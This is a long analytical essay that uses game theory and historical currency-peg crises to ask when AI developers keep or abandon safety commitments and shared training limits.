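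Anthropic did offer new facts to support changing its mind. It had expected that a model crossing a dangerous threshold would produce clear evidence, which would help persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high either. The political climate had also turned against regulation, which outsiders can check more easily than the evidence about biology risk.

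The company still believes in the safeguards. GovAI notes that the company still recommends a demanding RAND security level to the whole industry and did not lower any of its existing protections. But it gave up the idea of adopting the stricter measures alone, arguing that falling behind would itself be bad for safety.

This makes it very hard to tell whether a company has stopped believing in a commitment or just won't make the sacrifice it requires. A company that cares only about its market position would keep the promise if its rivals did the same, and so would a company that sincerely thinks the world is safer with a careful developer in front. A better test is a safeguard that takes money and effort but gives up little of the company's lead, because only the sincere company has a strong reason to adopt it. Anthropic has passed some of these tests. Its filters against weapons-related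 requests also block some harmless ones, which annoys customers, and running them took work from many parts of the company. Karnofsky isn't sure the filters were worth the effort, but the company kept running them. I count that as moderate evidence that Anthropic is sincere about safeguards, but as almost no evidence about whether it would keep a commitment to a long pause, which would require a far greater sacrifice.

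### The people left out of the calculation

The government's loss in the model includes unemployment and inflation, which its own citizens suffer, so it is at least a rough measure of what the peg is worth to the country. A developer's loss consists of things like revenue, staff, reputation and its lead over competitors. But if its AI model helped somebody make a biological weapon, most of the victims would have no connection to the company. It seems odd to analyse a safety promise with a formula that leaves out the harm to them.

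A prediction of what a developer will do can mostly leave out harm to outsiders, because a developer acts on the costs it counts. Let H be the extra harm to outsiders if the developer breaks its promise, in the same units as the other losses. The developer breaks the promise when the benefit exceeds its exit cost, C, but society as a whole would want it to do so only if the benefit exceeded C + H. With a benefit of 0.5, an exit cost of 0.4 and an H of 10, the developer breaks the promise when it clearly should have kept it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about insurance for AI companies, that competition and the struggle to survive push companies to take too little care over rare catastrophes. A company also can't lose more than everything it has, so beyond a certain size, a worse disaster doesn't add to its own losses.

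The objection does succeed against anyone who uses the model to judge whether leaving was right, because what is good for the developer may be bad for everyone else.

Many people at AI companies do care about outsiders, though, and the model can include this. When the possible harm is very large, even a little concern can be enough to make a company keep its promise. Suppose the company gives harm to outsiders 2 percent of the weight it gives its own losses. With an H of 10, this adds 0.2 to the cost of leaving and raises it to 0.6, which is enough for the company to keep the promise.

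That works only if the company believes that breaking the promise would cause harm. H is the harm this one developer would add, so it may be small if rivals will build an equally dangerous model a few months later anyway. If the company believes that its own presence at the frontier makes the world safer, it will think H is negative, and then the more it cares about outsiders, the sooner it will break the promise.

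Anthropic's critics think H is larger than the company thinks, partly because breaking one promise makes others less credible. Mowshowitz reports that some outsiders now consider the safety commitments of all AI laboratories worthless. A commenter on Karnofsky's post said that recommending safeguards to the industry without adopting them was like preaching veganism while eating meat. Anthropic bears only a small part of this harm, so it has little commercial reason to look for it. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's leaders also have a financial stake in how H is estimated.

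A regulator should do better, since it is supposed to act for the public. But it answers to the public of one country, and an AI catastrophe could kill people in many others.

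## When expecting abandonment brings it about

In the model with wages, a government whose exit cost lay in a middle range kept its peg if unions and employers trusted it and dropped the peg if they didn't. Speculators also have to predict what other speculators will do, because an attack may succeed only if enough of them join in. This can lead to self-fulfilling abandonment, in which a peg breaks because people expected it to, but would have survived if they had expected it to hold.

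### Two traders and three levels of reserves

Obstfeld illustrated the problem with a game for two traders. Each has 6 units of local currency, which the central bank will exchange for foreign money at one to one. Attacking the currency costs a trader 1 unit. If the bank runs out of reserves, it devalues, and foreign money becomes worth 50% more in local currency.

With reserves of 20, the peg is safe because the traders can buy only 12 units between them. With reserves of 6, either trader can exhaust the reserves alone and gain 2, which is half of 6, minus the cost of 1. If both attack, each gets 3 units and still gains 0.5. Attacking is therefore profitable regardless of what the other trader does, so the peg falls.

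With reserves of 10, the bank can withstand one trader but not both. Each trader then faces these payoffs:

| | Other trader attacks | Other trader stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1.5 | −1 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

Chamley (2012) compares a fixed exchange rate to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they work together. Suppose two traders can attack a currency whose central bank holds 10 units of reserves. A lone attacker buys 6 units, but the bank still has 4, so the peg holds and the attacker loses the 1 unit the attack cost. If both attack, they get 5 units each, and each gains 2.5 minus the cost of 1. A trader should therefore attack if the chance that the other will attack is above 40 percent. With the same reserves, the peg can survive or fall depending on what each trader expects the other to do.

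### Two developers and a shared limit

Suppose two AI developers have agreed not to train models above a certain size. If a regulator could stop both of them from breaking the limit, it would hold, like the peg with reserves of 20. If each company would gain by breaking it whatever the other did, it would fall, like the peg with reserves of 6. Between these cases, a developer might face payoffs like the following, which are invented:

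| | Other developer keeps the limit | Other developer abandons it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit | 0 | −2 |
| Abandon it | −1 | −1 |

A developer that abandons the limit loses 1 through resignations, reduced trust and a greater risk of accidents. A developer that keeps it loses nothing if the other does the same, but falls behind and loses 2 if the other abandons it. Each developer does best by copying the other, so it should abandon the limit if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so.

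In the currency game, traders profit by attacking together, and a trader who stays out loses nothing when the peg falls. Here, both developers end up worse off if they both abandon the limit, but one that keeps it while the other abandons it can lose a great deal. A developer may therefore abandon a limit it likes purely because it fears the other will.

All of this depends on the table's assumption that a developer loses 1 by breaking the limit alone. If it gained 1 from its head start instead, it would do better by breaking the limit whatever it expected its rivals to do. The developers would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, and the limit would fail even if they trusted each other. Expectations matter only if a developer would prefer to keep the limit when its rivals keep it.

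### How slight uncertainty settles the outcome

A theory with two possible outcomes can't predict when an attack will come. Morris and Shin (1998) note in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* that, by most accounts, the European pegs had been vulnerable for at least two years before they broke, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year. They traced the two outcomes to the unrealistic assumption that the peg's strength is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If each speculator instead sees the peg's strength with a slight private error, only one outcome is possible.

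A simple version of their model shows why. Let θ be the strength of a promise, measured as the share of possible attackers who must attack before it falls. An attacker loses c by attacking and gains 1 if the promise falls. When θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, the promise falls if everyone attacks and stands if nobody does.

Now suppose that each person sees θ with an error of at most ε in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely, and has no other information about it. Suppose also that people attack whenever the strength they see is below some level x\*. The share of people who attack is then

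(x\* − θ + ε)/2ε

The promise falls if this share is at least θ. At the dividing line θ\*, between promises that fall and promises that stand, the two are equal:

(x\* − θ\* + ε)/2ε = θ\*

Someone who sees exactly x\* thinks the true strength is equally likely to be anywhere within ε of it. For that person, the chance that the promise is weak enough to fall is

(θ\* − x\* + ε)/2ε = 1 − θ\*

The last step holds because the two fractions add up to 1. This person is on the border between attacking and staying out, so the expected gain must just cover the cost. That makes 1 − θ\* equal to c, or

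θ\* = 1 − c

The result is the same for any size of error, however small. A promise of strength 0.6 survives if an attacker gives up 0.5 by attacking, because the dividing line is then 0.5. If an attacker gives up only 0.3, the line rises to 0.7 and the same promise fails.

No other pattern of behaviour is stable. Anyone who sees a promise so weak that it will fall by itself will attack it. Someone who sees a slightly stronger promise expects that many others saw a weaker one, and so attacks too. With c at 0.3, this reasoning continues up to a strength of 0.7, where the chance of success has fallen to 30 percent and no longer exceeds the cost. The same reasoning works downwards from promises so strong that nobody would attack them, and stops at the same point.

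Raising the cost of an attack therefore saves some currency pegs, even if nobody's opinion of the government improves. Morris and Shin point out that a model with two outcomes can't help to judge such proposals, for example making currency trades more expensive. But later work found that their own result can fail, with both outcomes possible again, if public information is too precise compared with what people know privately.

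The formula needs a small change for AI developers, because a company that keeps a limit can be harmed if the limit falls. Let G be how much better off a company is for having abandoned a limit that falls, and K how much worse off it is for having abandoned one that stands. By the same reasoning, the dividing line is G/(G + K). In the table for the two developers, G and K are both 1, so the line is 0.5. If the loss from being left behind were 4 instead of 2, G would be 3 and the line would be 0.75. A limit of strength 0.6 would then fall, even though no company had become less honest.

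### A laboratory test

In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) had students in Frankfurt and Barcelona play the attack game. They ran 29 sessions, each with 15 students who could not talk to one another. In a standard session, each student chose between A and B 160 times. A paid a guaranteed 20 or 50 points. B, the attack, paid Y points if enough students chose it and nothing otherwise.

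The number Y varied between 10 and 90 and stood for the weakness of the peg, so a higher Y meant that fewer attackers were needed. In most sessions, an attack needed 11 of the 15 students to succeed when Y was 38, but only 4 when Y was 64. In about half of the sessions everyone saw Y, and in the others each student saw a private number within 10 points of it.

More than 90 percent of the students attacked only when the number they saw was above some cut-off. These are the average cut-offs in the standard sessions with the hurdle just described, next to the predictions of Morris and Shin's theory:

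| | Safe payoff of 20 | Safe payoff of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees Y: predicted | 44 | 64 |
| Everyone sees Y: observed | 38 | 53 |
| Private numbers: predicted | 42 | 66 |
| Private numbers: observed | 42 | 57 |

As the theory predicted, students attacked less readily when the safe payoff was higher, but they were usually more willing to attack than it implied. The theory allowed several outcomes when everyone in a group saw Y, yet these groups were about as predictable as the others. They attacked slightly more, since a lower cut-off means more attacks and Heinemann, in *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, puts theirs 3.6 points lower on average.

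The students played for around 14 to 22 euros, and they were more cautious in two sessions with much higher stakes. They also had many rounds to learn, while a shared AI limit might face only one serious test. The experiment is better evidence of which way public information pushes a group than of the exact point at which a promise would fail.

The direction of this effect depends on what the group stands to gain. Public information helped the students reach an outcome that paid them more, which in this game meant attacking. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, expect the opposite effect when several lenders must decide whether to abandon a struggling firm. The lenders do best if they all stay, so public information should help the firm. Developers who would all prefer to keep a limit are in the same position as the lenders.

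### One large player

The model assumes many tiny attackers, so it fits AI development badly, where a handful of companies lead. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) models a currency market with one large investor and many small ones. The large investor's presence makes the small ones more aggressive, so they attack the currencies of stronger economies than they otherwise would. This effect can be small or even zero, depending on how well informed the large and small investors are. It is much larger if the large investor's actions can signal what it knows.

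A rough calculation shows how much a visible move could matter for AI. Suppose a shared limit has strength 0.6, the dividing line is 0.5, and one developer makes up 30 percent of the industry. If that developer openly abandons the limit, only another 30 percent of the industry has to follow, which is 43 percent of the rest of the industry. That is below the line, so the limit falls. A large developer can also save a weak limit. A limit of strength 0.4 would normally fall, but if the same developer is visibly unable to leave, 57 percent of the rest of the industry would have to abandon it, which is above the line, so it survives.

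Krugman adds that a famous speculator may be able to start a crisis without much money, because his selling will set off attacks if traders believe it does. Obstfeld answers that he would be tempted to fake attacks for profit, so traders would have good reason to be wary. A developer that wants to escape a limit is similarly tempted to spread stories that its rivals are cheating.

### A defence that reveals weakness

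A government can try to discourage a speculative attack on its currency peg in advance, for example by raising interest rates. A very strong government has no need to do this and a very weak one would be wasting its effort, so *Coordination and Policy Traps*, by Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, concludes that only a government in a moderate position will do it. Speculators who see the defence can therefore infer that the peg is neither safe nor hopeless, and in that situation their beliefs about one another can decide the outcome.

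Speculators might all take a rise in interest rates as a sign of determination and stay out, or all take it as a sign of trouble and attack. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006), the published version of the model, describes the government as trapped, because the market's expectations determine even which policy is best for it. Several outcomes are possible again, despite the private errors that had left only one. *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change*, also by Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, shows that repeated attacks can also make several outcomes possible again, using a model in which speculators learn over time.

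Companies that share a limit on AI could face the same problem if they suddenly paid for more inspections. Rivals might conclude that the limit was now harder to break, or that somebody had been breaking it. If the companies agreed on the inspections at the start, rivals would have less reason to treat them as a sign of whether the limit was being kept.

### The dispute over self-fulfilling crises

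Krugman doubts that self-fulfilling beliefs explain many real crises. When worsening conditions are certain to end a currency peg, speculators attack as early as they can, as in the first-generation model, so self-fulfilling beliefs can't change the date. If conditions will probably but not certainly get worse, beliefs can affect the date, but less than the simple models suggest.

His approximation is easy to use. Suppose an attack can succeed once a currency is 10 percent overvalued, while the government would devalue without any attack at 20 percent. If conditions can't get worse, the peg might survive anywhere between these points. If there is always a 75 percent chance that they will get slightly worse, it can't survive beyond

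0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 12.5 percent

Krugman also thought the European crises of 1992 and 1993 had real economic causes. France, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Britain were all in recession and needed lower interest rates. But Germany had raised its rates to contain inflation after reunification, and countries that tied their currencies to the mark had to follow. Several economists had predicted the exchange-rate system would break up.

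In a reply published with Krugman's paper, Timothy Kehoe objected that the argument requires today's decision to depend on what people expect to happen tomorrow. In Obstfeld's wage model it doesn't, so the peg could still either hold or fall today even if people know it will fall tomorrow. When Kehoe combined the two approaches, knowing about tomorrow's devaluation made a self-fulfilling crisis possible in fewer cases but didn't rule it out.

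Kehoe thought Mexico had suffered a self-fulfilling panic. During 1994 its government had replaced much of its debt with short-term bonds linked to the dollar, so it constantly needed new lenders. After the devaluation in December, it offered $1.5 billion of these bonds at three auctions and sold only $143 million. Investors stayed away because they feared a default, and their absence made a default seem inevitable. Kehoe still held the government partly responsible, because a country with long-term debt has to borrow little at any one time and is much less exposed to a panic.

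Obstfeld objected that nobody had made the claim Krugman was attacking, that speculators could break any peg at any time. He compared pegs to banks. Some are strong enough to survive a run, some are doomed, and others would survive a patch of bad luck if their depositors didn't panic. His best example is France, which accepted the wider bands of 1993 only under heavy attack. The franc dipped temporarily, then returned to nearly its earlier value against the German mark. A government that had been bound to devalue would presumably have used the wider bands to let its currency fall.

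The economist Peter Garber pointed out in the same discussion that the data can't distinguish between the two theories. Anyone who believes that a crisis had real causes can say that speculators foresaw a change of policy, even if they were wrong. The two sides mostly disagree about how often a peg is in the range where beliefs decide whether it survives, since Krugman's own model has such a range whenever decline is uncertain. The French case suggests that this range is wide enough to matter, at least for a government with strong political reasons to keep its word.

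Krugman's argument may apply more strongly to a shared AI limit. If training a dangerous model gets cheaper every year, more companies will be able to break the limit, and the companies that agreed to it can see this coming. Beliefs might then affect only how long the limit lasts. A few extra years could still be valuable, because developers could use them to work on safety.

### An attempt to create common knowledge

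In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees request tools to slow automated AI research. The statement looks like an attempt to change what people at rival companies believe about one another. Its signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. They warn that automating AI research could speed up progress so much that no one could understand or control the resulting systems.

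John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Unlike a private survey, which could have found the same number of supporters, a public list lets every signer see who else has signed and know that the others can see it too. This can correct a mistake in which people at each company want a way to slow down but think their rivals don't.

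The statement is much weaker evidence that any company would keep a limit. Its signers ask for tools but do not promise to slow down, and their published comments give only personal views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If he is right, the statement also makes it common knowledge that no one will stop first.

Experiments give some reason to think that even non-binding announcements can help. Heinemann describes one by Qu (2013), in which groups of 12 people decided whether to invest in a project that succeeded only if enough of them joined. In some groups, people first announced whether they intended to invest, and everyone saw the total. Nobody had to do what they had announced, but these groups did better than groups that made no announcements. That result should carry over to AI developers only if each would prefer to keep a limit when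 the others keep it too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by dropping the limit whatever the others do, so it could sign a statement and carry on as before.

### "Others will race anyway"

People often argue that a company or country should not slow down because others will race anyway. That prediction can help cause the race if companies speed up because they believe it and their rivals speed up in response. It is self-fulfilling only if both sides react to each other. If a rival would continue at full speed whatever anyone else did, the prediction about that rival is just a correct forecast.

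In September 2026, after four leading American companies had endorsed a possible pause, Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that people expected China not to cooperate with a voluntary slowdown. Controlling AI might then require restrictions on Chinese models, and the American businesses that use those models because they are cheap and easy to adapt might revolt. In this account, the expectation weakens American support for a slowdown before China has decided anything.

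Published forecasts can also do harm. In another part of Qu's experiment, people could trade assets that paid out according to whether the investment succeeded, and everyone saw the price. The groups used the price to coordinate and did worse than groups without a market, even though the price combined what the traders knew. One laboratory result is not a good reason to suppress honest forecasts about AI, but forecasters could at least say what they would expect if rivals could verify one another's restraint.

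The fact that every company is racing doesn't show whether they race because they expect others to, for much the same reason that Garber gave about currency crises. A conditional offer would provide better evidence. A developer could promise to stop a particular kind of training if named rivals did the same and let inspectors check. If the rivals accepted, this would be strong evidence that they had been holding back because they expected others to keep racing. If they refused even though they could check one another, they would probably race whatever they expected others to do. A refusal would be weaker evidence if the inspections were unreliable or exposed trade secrets, because a company that wanted a limit might then refuse too.

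False alarms could also help show whether companies' beliefs about their rivals affect their behaviour. Suppose a false rumour spreads that a rival has secretly started a huge training run. If other companies bring their own projects forward, then relax when they learn the truth, their beliefs are affecting their behaviour. If their plans change only when new chips and money arrive, beliefs probably matter little. Researchers would need internal records to tell the difference, since public announcements can hide when a project really began.

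An easier method is to ask employees in private whether their company would stop racing if its rivals did, and whether they think those rivals would stop if their company did. If most expected their own company to stop but doubted that the others would, mistaken expectations could be driving much of the race. It is easy to say in a survey that a company would stop, so researchers would need to check the answers against what the companies do.

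The evidence so far is thin, but it suggests that expecting abandonment is partly what causes it among American developers. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* blame competitive pressure for their companies' reluctance to slow down alone. They also ask for tools to coordinate, which people who wanted to race regardless would have little reason to do. For China, Olson reports people's expectations, which are not evidence of how Chinese developers would respond to an offer they could verify.

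## Which currency pegs held and which broke

In the mid-1990s, economists disagreed about why currency pegs break, but most agreed that pegs rarely last. In *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates*, Obstfeld and Rogoff looked for countries that had kept a tightly fixed rate against any currency for five years or more. Excluding small tourist economies, oil states and dependent territories, they reported "literally only a handful". Later studies found more long-lived pegs.

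### How long pegs last

*The Nature of Exchange Rate Regimes* (Klein and Shambaugh, 2006) followed 125 countries from 1973 to 2004. It classified currencies by how their exchange rates moved, rather than by what governments said about them. A country counted as pegged if its month-end rate stayed within a band of plus or minus 2 percent for a calendar year. A devaluation ended a peg, even if the government fixed the currency again straight away. These rules gave 398 separate pegs.

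About 44 percent of the pegs lasted only one year, and 30 percent reached five years. In 1997, Klein and Marion found a similar pattern in Latin America and the Caribbean, with many very short pegs and a few long ones. They also found that a fixed rate was more likely to end after a new government took office, perhaps because new leaders can blame their predecessors for the devaluation.

A peg is less likely to break as it gets older. In Klein and Shambaugh's data, 56 percent of pegs survived into a second year, and 71 percent of those survived into a third. After three years, the chance of lasting another year was above 85 percent.

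Survival rates are even higher when measured across all pegs in force in a given year. On average, 82 percent of those pegs were still in place a year later and 55 percent five years later. These rates are higher because long-lasting pegs are counted in more years. If one country keeps a peg for ten years while another adopts a new one every January and drops it every December, ten of the eleven pegs fail within a year, but the lasting peg is half of those in force at any moment. An importer signing a contract should therefore use the rates for pegs in force, while someone judging a new peg should use the lower rates for new pegs. Most AI safety commitments are young and have changed often, so they are more like new pegs, although the percentages themselves don't apply to them.

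Klein and Shambaugh think Obstfeld and Rogoff wrote at an unusually bad time for pegs, just after crises in Europe, Mexico and French-speaking Africa had ended many long ones. On average, 17 countries had a peg at least five years old in 1994–98, compared with 36 in 2000.

Countries also tend to go back to pegging. Only 48 percent of floats lasted three years, and those that followed a long peg tended to be shorter. Bleaney and Tian (2017), in *Are Fixed Exchange Rates Still a Mirage?*, point out that many of these brief floats were really devaluations, in which the government moved the rate once and then kept pegging. Someone who had relied on the old rate still lost money. Similarly, an AI company that replaces its safety policy with a weaker one has a policy throughout but has not kept its original promise.

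Bleaney and Tian also extended the record to 2016. Among fixed currencies that did not switch to floating, the yearly chance of a change in the official rate fell from 10.9 percent in 1980–99 to 4.5 percent in 2000–16. The chance of switching to a float stayed at about 5 percent. Inflation had fallen, and the previous year's inflation was the most consistent predictor of a change. Up to about 20 percent inflation, each extra percentage point added roughly 0.4 points to the risk. When prices rise faster at home than abroad, a country's exports become too expensive at the fixed rate, and devaluing becomes more tempting. A shortage of speculative money does not explain the drop in rate changes, because international capital flows were as large as ever.

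Their results also cast doubt on the idea that pegs get stronger with age. When they compared different countries, each extra year of a fixed rate lowered the risk of a change by about 1.3 points, but the effect disappeared when they compared each country only with itself at other times. Old pegs may last because they belong to countries that were good at pegging from the start. Similarly, a safety policy that has lasted five years may reflect well on the company, but it hasn't necessarily become harder to break.

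### Signs of trouble

In *Speculative Attacks on Pegged Exchange Rates* (1994), Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz looked for warning signs of such attacks in 22 countries between 1967 and 1992. They identified attacks by large movements in exchange rates, interest rates and reserves, so they could include attacks that governments had defeated. Attacks outside Europe's exchange rate system tended to follow budget deficits, fast money growth and inflation, as first-generation models predict, but economies inside it looked much the same before attacks as in calm periods. In a 1995 follow-up covering 20 industrial countries from 1959 to 1993, they found that many attacks came without clear warning.

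Predicting which attacks will succeed is even harder. Eichengreen and Rose (2003), in *Does It Pay to Defend against a Speculative Attack?*, compared 92 successful attacks with 184 failed ones, using data on 89 countries from 1960 to 1998. Growth, inflation, budget deficits and political conditions beforehand were about the same in both groups. The outcome may often depend on how much a government is willing to bear, which statistics don't record, or annual figures may be too crude to show the difference.

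### Do high interest rates save a peg?

Raising interest rates makes a speculative attack more expensive but may not stop it. *Do high interest rates defend currencies during speculative attacks?* (Kraay, 2003) found no systematic relationship between interest rates and the outcome of an attack. An earlier version of the study covered more than 300 attacks in rich and developing countries.

Arithmetic explains part of this. Drazen (2003), in *Interest Rate Defense against Speculative Attack as a Signal*, calculates that an expected overnight devaluation of 0.5 percent cancels out an annual interest rate of over 500 percent. A 5 percent chance of a 10 percent devaluation overnight is enough to make the expected devaluation 0.5 percent.

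But Kraay's result doesn't show that raising interest rates is useless. Drazen describes another large study, by Stefan Hubrich, which found that countries with low reserves were more likely to raise rates in defence. If the weakest pegs get the largest rate rises, rate rises will look less effective than they are. Kraay also counted an attack as failed only if the central bank lost at least 20 percent of its reserves in a month without a large devaluation soon after. A rate rise that frightened speculators away within a few hours would have prevented such a loss, so his sample would have missed it.

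Goderis and Ioannidou (2008) repeated Kraay's work with a better measure of monetary policy and added data on companies' short-term debts. Where these debts were low, raising interest rates made a successful attack less likely. The effect shrank as debts grew and eventually reversed. This makes sense, because speculators have reason to expect a rate rise to end soon if it bankrupts local firms.

### Britain, Sweden and France, 1992–93

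Large samples leave out most of what governments were thinking, so individual crises are useful too. The figures in this table are approximate.

| Peg | Interest rates | Reserves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, September 1992 | Raised from 10 to 12 percent in a day, with 15 percent announced | Large sums spent within days | Left on 16 September |
| Sweden, September–November 1992 | Overnight rate of 500 percent in September | Heavy losses in the last week | Floated on 19 November |
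| France, July 1993 | Overnight rate of around 10 percent | Used up, then borrowed | Band widened from 2.25 to 15 percent either side on 2 August |
| Thailand, May–July 1997 | Very high for borrowers abroad, much lower at home | $32 billion reported, about $3 billion free to use | Floated on 2 July |
| Hong Kong, August 1998 | Overnight rates had briefly reached almost 300 percent in October 1997 | More than $90 billion | Held |
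| Argentina, 2001–02 | Peso loans far more expensive than dollar loans | Fell from $25 billion to $15 billion during 2001 | Dropped in January 2002 |
| Switzerland, January 2015 | −0.25 percent on banks' deposits | About 500 billion francs, and rising | Dropped on 15 January |
| Denmark, January–February 2015 | Cut from −0.05 to −0.75 percent | Rose above 700 billion kroner | Held |

Britain and France both wanted lower interest rates than Germany's, and both had committed to the European exchange rate system, though Britain had joined only in October 1990. Britain was in a recession, and most of its mortgages had variable rates, so a rate rise quickly affected millions of households. On the afternoon of 16 September 1992, the government announced an increase to 15 percent. It abandoned the peg that evening, before the increase took effect.

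French governments had built their economic policy around a strong franc for about a decade, and they wanted a single European currency. Inflation was lower in France than in Germany, so the franc was not obviously overvalued. With German help, France withstood a heavy speculative attack in September 1992, but it could not withstand the next one, in July 1993, without a wider trading band for the franc.

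The second-generation model explains the contrast between Britain and France fairly well. Leaving would have harmed French leaders more than British ones, and high interest rates hurt British households sooner. The model explains the timing less well. Britain's recession had begun two years before the attack, and the franc came under its heaviest pressure ten months after it had withstood an earlier severe test.

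Eichengreen and Wyplosz (1993) thought that a speculative attack on a peg might cause its own success. The Maastricht Treaty required countries to go two years without devaluing before they joined the single currency. A country forced to devalue might lose its chance to join, and with it the main reason for putting up with high interest rates. It could then loosen its policies, which would make the speculators right. France only partly fits this theory, because its government kept interest rates high even after the bands widened.

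In September 1992, Sweden raised its interest rate to 500 percent for a few days to defend the krona. The country was in a banking crisis, and high rates made the banks' bad loans worse. In November the central bank lost large reserves in less than a week before it let the krona float. Nobody could have used the second-generation model of currency crises to predict that Sweden would give up after two months.

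### Two currency boards

A currency board is an unusually strict peg, in which a central bank must back the money it issues with foreign reserves. Hong Kong fixed its dollar at 7.80 to the US dollar in 1983, and Argentina fixed the peso at one US dollar by law in 1991. Since neither could freely print money, both looked well protected from the drain on reserves that first-generation models describe.

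In August 1998, speculators sold Hong Kong dollars and bet that Hong Kong shares would fall. Under the currency board, their sales automatically pushed up interest rates, and higher rates tend to lower share prices, so they could make money even if the peg held. The authorities responded by buying about $15 billion of shares, and the peg survived. Neither standard model includes speculators who can profit from a failed attack, or a government that defends its currency in the stock market.

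Hong Kong had very large reserves, little public debt and fairly flexible wages, but keeping the peg still badly hurt its economy. Output fell by almost 6 percent in 1998, and consumer prices then fell for several years.

Argentina entered a recession in 1998 that lasted until the peg broke. Brazil devalued in 1999, which made Argentine exports less competitive, and the government's debts, mostly in foreign currency, kept growing. Some provinces paid their employees in small bonds that circulated as money, which partly got around the restriction on printing money. Reserves backed the central bank's money but did not cover the much larger sum in bank accounts. In late 2001 savers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and on 1 December the government announced tight limits on cash withdrawals. By the end of the month the president had resigned and Argentina had announced a default.

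The first-generation model fits Argentina better than it fits Hong Kong, if rising debt takes the place of printed money. But it leaves out the banking panic, and the central bank still held about $15 billion in reserves when the peg ended. Leaving the peg also did enormous damage, because so many Argentines had borrowed in dollars while earning pesos. Output fell by 11 percent in 2002, and the peso lost about two-thirds of its value.

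Argentina's experience is a reason for caution about strengthening AI promises mainly by adding penalties. The penalty for abandoning its peg seems to have delayed the break and made it more destructive, while the recession and debts that made the peg hard to keep kept getting worse. Penalties do more for promises that are only mildly tempting to break. AI developers also differ from Argentina because dropping a safety policy doesn't usually cause a company to default on its debts.

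### Switzerland and Denmark, 2015

In September 2011, the Swiss central bank set a limit of 1.20 francs per euro to stop its currency from getting too strong. Investors wanted francs, which the bank could create in any amount, so it printed them and bought euros. Denmark's central bank could do the same with kroner.

Some pegs face the reverse of the usual attack, and their survival depends on how much foreign money the central bank is willing to hold. *I Don't Want Your Dollars* (Goldstein and Neumeyer, 2026) describes Bretton Woods this way.

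The Swiss central bank dropped its limit on the franc's value without warning on 15 January 2015. The franc jumped, and the bank's foreign assets lost about 78 billion francs, roughly 12 percent of Switzerland's annual output, according to *A central bank strategy for defending a currency peg* (2020). Investors then bought Danish assets, which put pressure on Denmark's peg. The Danish central bank cut interest rates four times in less than three weeks and bought huge amounts of foreign currency, while the government stopped selling bonds so that foreigners would have fewer Danish assets to buy. The pressure faded in the spring, and the bank later sold much of the currency it had bought.

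Only a model that includes willingness to defend a peg can explain why Denmark's held and Switzerland's broke. Denmark had kept its currency steady against Germany's, and then the euro, since the 1980s, and the policy had broad political support. Switzerland had presented its limit on the franc's rise against the euro as an emergency measure, and the European Central Bank was about to start buying enough bonds that the euro would probably weaken further.

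Defending the limit also increased the loss the Swiss National Bank would take if it left later. The bank lost about 16 francs on every 100 it held in foreign currency, so buying another 100 billion francs' worth of euros would have added around 16 billion to the loss. A central bank that expects to leave at some point therefore has a reason to do it soon. The simple second-generation model leaves this out because it assumes a fixed exit cost. It also doesn't explain why the Swiss left in January instead of waiting a few weeks to see how strong the pressure became.

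The Swiss case is a poor match for a pause pledge, because the Swiss central bank could print the francs it needed to hold its peg, and a developer has no similar way to restore a shrinking lead. The case is closer to a pledge to keep a safeguard that a rich company could easily afford for years, such as extra testing. If the company drops that safeguard, a lack of resources is unlikely to be the reason.

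### Thailand's hidden losses

Thailand reported about $32 billion in reserves at the end of June 1997, but by the time the baht floated, its central bank had committed all but about $3 billion. The bank had been defending the baht with forward contracts, which are agreements to deliver dollars at a set price on a later date. The dollars stayed in the published total until the contracts came due.

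The first-generation model explains why Thailand's peg could not last. The government had run budget surpluses for years, but companies and finance houses had borrowed heavily in dollars, property loans had gone bad, and the central bank was lending large sums to keep the finance houses open. That lending had much the same effect on the reserves as printing money to cover a deficit. In the model, everyone knows the size of the reserves, but in Thailand only part of the market knew how many dollars the central bank had already promised. The model also doesn't explain why the crisis spread to countries as different as Indonesia and South Korea.

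An AI developer can also commit its reserves, such as its lead over rivals, without outsiders knowing. Suppose it is four months ahead but has signed contracts to deliver a better model in the spring. Outsiders who know only about the lead may think the developer has room for a long delay, when a delay of a few weeks would break the contracts. Asking what a company has promised customers and investors is therefore as useful as estimating its lead.

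### After the break

Losing a peg to an attack usually harms the economy, but the damage passes fairly quickly. In Eichengreen and Rose's data, growth averaged about 3 percent a year before both successful and failed attacks. It dropped to almost zero in the year of a successful attack and the year after, then recovered. After failed attacks, it hardly changed. Eichengreen and Rose estimate that losing a peg costs about 3 percent of annual output, or roughly a year's growth.

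An involuntary exit from a peg may damage confidence, since investors no longer know what will guide policy. Britain and Sweden limited the damage by quickly adopting inflation targets. Three weeks after losing its peg, Britain announced that it would aim for inflation between 1 and 4 percent, and by January 1993 it had cut interest rates to 6 percent. Sweden announced its target that month. Brazil also adopted an inflation target after losing its peg.

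Comparing governments that fought off an attack with those that didn't may still exaggerate the benefit of a defence, because the successful governments may have had strengths that the data don't capture. Eichengreen and Rose tried several statistical methods to allow for this, and the result held. Their average also hides the opposite experiences of Britain and Argentina. Britain's peg was hurting its economy, and the country gave it up without bringing down its banks, while Argentina's banks and borrowers had built their finances around the peg.

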